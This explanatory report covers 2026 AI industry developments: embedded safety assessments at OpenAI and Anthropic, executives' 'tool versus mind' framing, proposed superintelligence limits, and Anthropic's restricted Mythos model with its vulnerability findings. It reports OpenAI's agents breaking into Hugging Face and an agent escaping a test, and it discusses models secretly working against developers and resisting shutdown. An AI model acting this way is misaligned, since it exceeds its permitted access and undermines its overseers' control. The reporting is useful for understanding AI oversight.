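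Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but they are hard to separate because the same information could help a competitor and make the race between developers more dangerous. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust only the company it assessed.

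### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors published them.

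The specific terms differ between Apollo and Transluce. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for Transluce.

| Evaluator | Assignment | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, no veto |
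| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can request redactions; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

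Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI turned down. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI wanted these first assessments to focus on training and internal use, but the public will not see Transluce's results on internal models.

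METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and these terms fall short of it. Transluce said its access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that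 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Three safety researchers also accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired them, reportedly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety project, so they have a grievance, but the program's published terms support their main point. OpenAI linked the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had agreed to independent assessments, rather than to Altman's stronger pledge.

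An earlier investigation shows why time and access matter. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at the company over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The new assessments last longer, but thezvi points out that none is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

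## Tool or mind: how companies have described AI, 2023 to 2026

The leaders of several AI companies have told the public that AI is a tool, and some of them have also called it a species, a mind or a workforce. But Apollo, one of the assessors OpenAI gave access to in November 2026, has the job of finding out whether models could secretly work against their developers, a concern that does not arise with ordinary software such as a spreadsheet.

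### "A tool, not a creature"

In May 2023, Altman told senators that GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature, and that people had a great deal of control over how they used it. That was a fair description of GPT-4, which mostly answered one question at a time, but his reassurance covered only the product then on sale. In a post on governing superintelligence the same month, OpenAI warned about GPT-4's successors and suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast the abilities of the most advanced systems grew each year.

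In a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile opinion piece, Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. He feared that people and machines would fight if both wanted to be the dominant species, and he hoped they would merge instead. The post was about future machines, so it does not contradict his testimony about GPT-4.

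Altman kept using the word "tool" as the systems changed. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, an online account of an October 2025 livestream, reports him as saying that OpenAI had once imagined AGI as an oracle, but that he now thought it mattered more to make tools people could use to build their own futures. In the same livestream, Pachocki presented the goal of having an AI by September 2026 that could work at the level of a research intern. In OpenAI's April 2026 principles, Altman compared AI with steam engines and electricity, though he expected people to do far more with it.

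### From "digital species" to AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business in March 2024. In a TED talk the next month, he said people should think of AI, metaphorically, as something like a new digital species. He argued that AI systems do more than a mere tool can, because they remember, show personality, reason to some extent and can act by themselves if people let them.

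In an August 2025 essay, he urged companies to build AI for people and not to be a person. He saw no evidence that existing models were conscious, but thought that within two or three years developers could build one that seemed so. He feared that many people would then believe it was conscious and campaign for AI rights or even citizenship. He listed memory, personality and the ability to act alone among the ingredients of such a system. In his 2024 talk, he had described these same features as making AI more than a tool.

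Suleyman changed his mind about which description of AI was useful. In 2024 he worried that "tool" would make people underestimate AI, and in 2025 he worried that they would mistake it for a person. He can hold both views consistently, by thinking that a machine resembles a species in what it does but feels nothing. Microsoft sells an assistant, Copilot, that has a memory and a friendly manner, so his own products need some of the features he warned about. In November 2025 he announced a Microsoft team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

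### The "alien mind"

The phrase "alien mind" comes from the title of an essay that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on September 6, 2026. He explained that developers grow AI more than they design it. They repeat a simple optimization step many times with an enormous amount of computing power, producing a system whose overall behavior nobody can fully describe. He argued that because this process is so different from the one that produced human intelligence, nobody can assume that AI will follow human principles or apply them to new situations as a person would. He used "alien" to mean different and hard to predict, and did not claim that models feel anything.

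Huang rejects this kind of description. In an interview summarized by the website Summify, he said that AI is sophisticated computer software, not something biological or alien, and that people already understand a good deal about it. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that in September he said it was irresponsible and unscientific to predict that AI could destroy humanity within a few years.

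Pachocki would presumably agree that AI is software, but he doubted that anyone can predict its behavior. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers that determine what a model does, so calling a model software doesn't show that anyone can predict what it will do.

People outside OpenAI also compare AI to aliens. In October the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton responded to Huang's criticism of his predictions by saying that people are creating "alien beings" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton left Google in 2023, so a sales motive is a weaker explanation for his wording than it might be for Pachocki's.

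Huang does not play down what AI can do. Two days after Pachocki's essay, he declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He was responding to GPT-6 Astra, a new model that OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. On another occasion he said that no researcher had any reasonable ability to create a "god AI", by which he meant one that fully understood language, molecules, proteins and physics (TechRadar, *'Don't be a doomer'*). The two statements are compatible, because AGI could fall well short of a "god AI". They also suit a chip company, because they make AI sound powerful enough to justify buying more chips but too harmless to need new laws.

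### Altman's objection to "neutral"

At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in mid-September, Altman criticized another part of the tool framing, the idea that tools are neutral. He said the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was "not neutral technology" and not what OpenAI wanted its technology to do. According to Financial Express, he also disliked hearing AI tools described as neither good nor bad, because companies' choices about them have real consequences.

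People usually call a technology neutral to say that the user decides whether it helps or harms. By rejecting the word, Altman accepted that the developer shares responsibility. In 2022 OpenAI had asked European legislators to place most duties on whoever put a model to a high-risk use. Anthropic had made a similar point in its first letter on SB 1047 but had also proposed legal liability. In the Dreamforce remarks that Financial Express quotes, Altman proposed no legally enforceable duty and said the world should trust companies to do the right thing.

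### A trillion AIs instead of one

By late October Altman was talking about AI systems almost as if they were citizens. He said on a podcast that he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than a single AI with an IQ of a trillion. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Altman reasoned that society is robust because many people collaborate and keep one another in check, and he hoped that many AIs could do the same. He had previously worried that AI would develop toward one central mind.

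Altman has described two ways AI could go very badly, according to Clubic's *« Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir »* ("He doesn't want to leave me too much power"). People could lose control to systems far more capable than themselves, or one person or company could become too powerful. Having many AIs is a better answer to concentrated power than to the loss of control. People check one another partly because they differ, but many copies of one model would share its faults and might all fail in the same situation. AIs could act as independent checks only if they came from many developers, or at least were trained differently.

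A crowded field also suits OpenAI, which has strong rivals. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes a staff briefing on a possible future in which one developer's self-improving AI shuts out all competitors. Altman called that outcome "terrible", but reportedly also said that OpenAI must not lose ground.

In the podcast interview, Altman said that containing and monitoring powerful models would work only up to a point, and that people would eventually need to be confident that the models wanted humans to stay in control. People don't need a tool to want anything in order to control it, so by then he was no longer describing AI as a tool in the 2023 sense.

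OpenAI changed the Model Spec, its rulebook for its models, in the same week. Parekh notes that the new version calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" because the models now do much more. The rulebook still describes the model as something people direct. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. But OpenAI also asks the model to understand what people really intend, to be honest and to care. OpenAI admitted that its models do not yet fully meet the document's standards.

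### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and says a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

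OpenAI argued that people might be unable to check or control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. This goes further than most warnings about AI, which concern machines with the wrong goals.

To place the thresholds, OpenAI wants to use *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

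perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. If the chance were one in five, the perplexity would be 5. Lower scores are better, so an upper limit on intelligence would mean a lower limit on perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate it precisely, but it has drawbacks as a legal or industry standard. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and allows for differences in how models divide it into tokens. They also rank models against one another without measuring how far any model is ahead of people, which is the gap OpenAI wants to limit. Nor do they measure what a model will try to do. OpenAI seems to recognize this last problem, since it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on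 whether people can still monitor the model.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The proposal therefore lacks most of the details needed to check a pledge. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman acknowledged that it was a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and wrote, "It is not a natural position for me to be excited about".

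Some of what OpenAI did alongside the proposal required more sacrifice than the proposal itself. It said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, despite a real competitive disadvantage, and it decided to publish its perplexity scores, which help rivals judge its progress. But OpenAI would also benefit from shared limits, since they would bind its competitors too.

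### Cruelty to models

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reported that the ban would take effect on November 12 and covered only extreme cases. Users may still get frustrated, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake.

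The case for the ban is that it hardly affects ordinary users and would prevent real harm if models could suffer. Suleyman, who believes that AI is not conscious and does not suffer, later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", TechSpot reported in December in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*. He argued that models would become very hard to control if their developers told them in training that their welfare mattered.

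His argument about control does not require models to be conscious, because a model that had learned to protect its own welfare might resist correction or shutdown even without feelings. To test this, researchers could train two models the same way, except that only one is trained on statements that its welfare matters, and compare how they respond to being switched off. The argument applies more directly to what developers teach models than to a rule about how users behave, although models may also learn from public text about the rule.

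Clubic reports that Musk warned in October against "torturing" a superintelligence because it might seek revenge. Suleyman also thinks that the treatment of AI could affect whether people can control it, but he fears instead teaching it to care about how people treat it.

Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions, though those reasons don't affect whether a model can suffer. Anthropic's uncertainty about its models' moral status makes them sound remarkable, while Microsoft sells assistants to businesses that want software that follows instructions.

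### Four claims in one phrase

These disputes are hard to follow partly because "only a tool" combines at least four claims:

- It acts only when someone tells it to.
- It has no aims that conflict with its user's.
- It is not conscious.
- People answer for what it does.

All four are true of a hammer, but other things fit some and not others.

| | Acts only when told | No conflicting aims | Not conscious | People answer for it |
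|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | True | True | True | True |
| Program that trades shares all day | False for each single trade | True | True | True |
| Video feed tuned to keep people watching | False | False for a user who wants to stop | True | True |
| Guide dog | False | Mostly true | False | True, usually of the owner |
| AI agent that breaks out of a test to finish its task | False | False | Probably true | True, if someone can establish who was at fault |

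Companies increasingly sell AI as something that does not wait for instructions. OpenAI's Frontier service, launched in February 2026, offers businesses "AI coworkers", and TechRadar quotes Huang as saying that AI and robots could relieve labor shortages as "AI immigrants". In practice, agents still often depend on people. According to OpenAI's own figures from September 2026, reported by Fortune, more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People also still set the research priorities and did nearly all of the high-level planning.

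A company can call the same product a tool and an agent without contradicting itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals with some independence but gets its objectives and limits from people. On their account, such a system can act autonomously without having humanlike intentions or any moral responsibility. This supports Huang's language, but anyone who relies on it has to give up the claim that AI acts only when told, which is much of the reason people find the word "tool" reassuring.

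Whether AI has conflicting aims depends partly on what "aim" means. A chess program desires nothing, but it behaves as if it wants to win, and a player who assumes it does will predict its moves well. So an agent can have an aim that conflicts with its user's without having a mind. Pachocki separates *goal alignment*, which is whether an AI tries to do the task it has been given, from *value alignment*, which is whether it acts reasonably when the instructions are unclear or the situation is new. He wrote that the agents that broke into Hugging Face refrained from manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He also expects that an agent trained to do harm would probably go beyond what its malicious operator intended.

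Nvidia evidently takes this possibility seriously. It offers an open-source system for containing and monitoring agents, which about 100 companies support, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Calls OpenAI ‘One Of The Most Consequential Companies In History’*. Agents would need little containment if they did only what people told them. Huang considers this work compatible with his optimism, because he thinks progress in AI and progress in AI safety are the same thing.

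The claim that AI is not conscious has the most expert support, but it is the least reassuring about safety, because an AI can crash a power grid without being conscious. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that experts agree no existing AI is sentient, though most think sentient AI is possible.

Responsibility for harm depends on law and custom, whatever AI turns out to be. Employers often have to pay for the mistakes of their employees, who are conscious and have their own aims. A company could therefore call AI a mind and still accept full liability, or call it a tool and blame the user. Huang holds developers responsible. In September he said that companies unable to contain their models should close their laboratories, according to Miranda (2026), in *El jefe de NVIDIA no se anda con rodeos*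 ("The head of Nvidia doesn't beat around the bush").

### Does the wording change what people think?

Critics often warn that humanlike language misleads the public about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this at New York University in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited 815 people in the United States online between January and May 2026 and asked them questions about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles.

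Four of the five groups read neutral explanatory texts about either language models or recommendation systems. Each text came in two versions with the same content but different wording. One version of the text on language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers had the fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI to check whether one reading session could change anyone's mind.

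Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of a change means that the results were ten times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. A Bayes factor can also provide evidence that opinions did not change, which an ordinary significance test cannot do, but it does not measure the size of a change.

| Topic | After reading about dangers | Humanlike compared with plain wording |
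|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | Less positive; 147,324 in favor of a change | Evidence of no difference |
| Whether safety testing works | Less confident; 36.87 in favor of a change | Evidence of no difference |
| Whether people may lose control of AI | Inconclusive | Evidence of no difference |
| Whether AI will replace workers, overall | 7.01 in favor of no change | Evidence of no difference |
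| How responsible users are for harm | 4.83 in favor of no change | Evidence of no difference |
| How responsible developers are for harm | 3.27 in favor of no change | Evidence of no difference |

The right-hand column combines both technologies. Only one of the 13 outcomes there was inconclusive, the one on whether AI would become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, more outcomes were inconclusive, including those on loss of control and whether to blame the user or the AI itself.

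For the text about dangers, the finding about society is the best supported. The finding about safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, always in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions. This matters less for the comparison between humanlike and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions.

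The experiment measured only the immediate reactions of English speakers on a website whose users are not typical of the US population. A small effect could matter if millions of people read such language every day. The wording was also mild compared with "alien mind" or "digital species", and participants did not read it as a statement from a company. Still, the results give little support to the idea that an executive can calm or alarm people just by choosing different verbs.

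The abilities an AI is described as having do change how people react to it. Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 people, who read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people attribute a mind to the AI and show moral concern for AI in general, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. Describing the AI as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of describing it as autonomous on how sentient it seemed.

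The findings of Hou and colleagues and Pauketat and colleagues are compatible, because the first study changed the style and kept the content, while the second changed what the AI could do. They suggest that "only a tool" can reassure people when they take it as a claim about what AI can do, especially that it does not act on its own. They also partly support Suleyman's prediction that people who believe AI can feel will want to protect it. But autonomy had no effect on which AI policies people preferred, so a company that calls its product an agent may make people more nervous without making them want different laws. The effect of sentience on these preferences was inconsistent.

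Outside the laboratory, people were already comparing AI with humans more often. For *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), almost 12,000 Americans completed the sentence "AI is like…" between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers grouped the answers into 20 common metaphors, including tools, brains, gods and thieves. They used a language model to estimate whether each metaphor fit better with "he" or "she" than with "it". "AI is a teacher" scores as humanlike, for example, because "he is a teacher" is more natural than "it is a teacher".

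Over that period, people's metaphors for AI became 34% more humanlike and 41% warmer. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. The metaphors and the impressions behind them accounted for about a fifth of the differences in trust between people. Cheng and colleagues could not show that the metaphors caused the trust, since people who already trust AI may choose kinder comparisons. The survey also ended before AI agents became common.

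People outside technology companies are also trying to define AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and on interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 of them in 2021 and the rest in 2023. It describes a continuing debate over whether AI is a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind". It also finds that people rely on familiar pictures of AI partly because the news changes so quickly and because it is hard to decide who is responsible for what AI does. The study was meant to develop a theory, so it does not show which picture is prevailing or who has done most to spread it.

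The shift that Cheng and colleagues measured began around the time Altman called GPT-4 a tool, when many Americans were using chatbots for the first time. A chatbot that says "I", remembers its user and sounds sympathetic may shape how people picture AI more than anything an executive calls it.

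## Spring 2026: A model called too dangerous to release, and a new message about jobs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, a few weeks after a data leak had revealed the model's existence, and gave it only to selected organizations. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a far less capable model, in 2019, it listed things that people might do with it, whereas Anthropic reported things that Mythos had already done, such as finding serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

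Journalists again summed up the decision as "too dangerous to release". Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

### What Anthropic claimed

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in software, and an *exploit* is a working method of using that weakness, for example to crash a machine or take control of it. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was much better than its earlier models at both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers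 repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos to find ways of running code on other machines, left it working overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

Outsiders could not check most of this, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged the problem and published *hashes* of some findings. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and it changes if anyone edits the document. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that readers could confirm that Anthropic had the finding in April and judge how serious the flaw was.

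Eleven outside organizations joined Project Glasswing at the start, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before similar models became widely available. Willison (2026) supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. German banks were soon consulting the authorities about the risks, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

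### Altman's bomb shelter

On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced a restricted security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It refuses fewer requests than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and can analyze programs without their source code. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was starting with vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers because the model was more permissive. It was also opening its wider security program to thousands of individuals whose identities it had verified. OpenAI did not think anyone should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves".

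About a week later, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes his parody of the pitch, in which a seller says "we have built a bomb, we were about to drop it on your head" and then offers a bomb shelter for $100 million. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* ("Sam Altman compares the Mythos model to dropping a bomb") reports that Altman also said some people had long wanted to keep AI in fewer hands, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it. But he conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate, and that developers would have to release some very dangerous models differently.

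The comparison reverses who provided the $100 million, which Anthropic offered participants as free credit before charging them. Altman's own company was also restricting access to a security model at the time. The two companies disagreed about how many defenders should get such tools and who should choose those defenders. Altman had a reasonable case on that point, since a business that Anthropic had not selected could not use Mythos to check its software.

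The technology writer Om Malik made a broader accusation in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026). He argued that a company that confesses to danger presents itself as the one honest actor, and so escapes demands for proof. He called the method "controlled revelation", in which each claim is defensible but the company chooses which truths to show and in what order. This describes the thousands of undisclosed flaws fairly well, but it fits the claims about exploits less well because the British government had already tested the model when Malik wrote in June.

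### From "no company" to a public release

On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing models like Mythos and causing severe harm. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from allowing a handful of users to selling a public version.

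Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Anthropic blocked Fable's answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that in most cases a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In early data, at least 95% of sessions never used the weaker model. Vetted partners got a separate version, Claude Mythos 5. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price Anthropic had announced for Mythos Preview.

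Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the company released Fable because it had become more confident in its safeguards. This matched Anthropic's April plan to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. But the company had also filed confidentially for a share listing just over a week before the release, and a popular new product would help sell the shares. If outsiders had tested the safeguards in May and repeated the tests in June, the results would have shown whether the safeguards had improved enough to justify Anthropic's greater confidence.

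### Was the leap in hacking ability real?

Two days after the release, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. The research group combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that skeptics who considered the two models equally good had often relied on results for an early version of Mythos, or on tests too easy to show a difference between the models.

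The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos on something closer to a real attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

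The claim about exploits has the best support and mattered most to Anthropic's decision. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had worried more about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks than about its ability to find flaws.

The evidence that Mythos is much better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners a great deal of free computing to search with, so the increase may be due to more searching rather than a better model. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. In curl, a heavily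 audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

To settle the question, someone would have to give an older model the same code and budget. Mozilla's experience comes closest to such a test. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported the comparison but gave no budget for either search.

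Early users described more practical advantages. One said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that Mythos found more than earlier models even with a weaker prompt, which means less skilled people can use it. Cisco's security chief said it scanned code faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. People still had to direct the models and check their findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

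### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has checked it repeatedly. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

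| | September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| – reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| – not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| – duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| – marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of everything Anthropic's models had flagged, but about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to the maintainers who could fix them. Most of the rest were waiting for Anthropic to review them. The company said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Maintainers were overloaded too, and some had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down its reports.

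The ledger's fix count is a poor measure of the whole project because it probably leaves out many fixes. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch flaws in their own software, and these fixes never appear in the ledger.

Garrity's figures on severity raise more doubt about the original claim. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. In April, Anthropic had reported that experts it hired gave the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers know better than outsiders whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though some may prefer to play down flaws in their own work. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had assessed 34 of the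 45 reports he received by November and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

These numbers do not refute the warning. If the unfixed flaws are real, slow repairs leave more of them open to attack, as Anthropic feared. The numbers are stronger evidence against the promise that Glasswing would give defenders a head start, at least in open-source software. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity also found that attackers were known to have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. But the company had warned mainly about what attackers could do with a similar model, and those attackers could also exploit flaws that Anthropic had not reported.

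### The attacks that autumn

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said AI-assisted attacks had increased significantly since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* ("United Kingdom records increase in AI-driven cyberattacks since September"), some had broken into systems or knocked services offline. The attackers took automated tools that defenders use to test their own networks and combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI.

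UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the tools rapidly tried weak passwords and exploited other simple weaknesses, many of which organizations had neglected for years. They did not rely on the skills that made Mythos remarkable, and they did not need new flaws or even known, unpatched ones. Many ordinary attacks don't need such flaws either. In the year to August, 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ways, two of which were phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

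The autumn attacks thus support Anthropic's general prediction that AI would make hacking cheaper and more frequent. But they provide little evidence about the danger of expert exploit writing, and don't show that any attacker used a Mythos-class model. There is some separate evidence that the danger was real. While Mythos was still restricted, HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reported Google's confirmation that criminals or other hostile groups had used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

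Nobody can know how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April. A calm spring could mean that the precaution worked or that the danger was exaggerated. Skeptics pointed out that no catastrophe had followed the launch of GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI rated that model well below the version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners were using.

### The White House reconsiders

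Fifteen months after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, the New York Times reported that President Trump was considering government oversight of new AI models. According to the passage Noahpinion quotes, the administration was discussing an executive order to create a working group of officials and technology executives. One option was a formal government review of new models, which Noahpinion describes as vetting before release.

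The newspaper's sources were US officials and other people who knew about the talks. It said Trump's hands-off policy had changed the month before, after Anthropic announced Mythos and warned of a cybersecurity "reckoning". The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic had also been discussing the model's abilities with officials directly, so they may have reacted more to private briefings than to the public warning.

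A review could delay Anthropic's own products, so the warning looks worse for the company's business than Altman implied with his bomb-shelter joke. The review could also help large developers, because their executives would be in the group that examined the procedures.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

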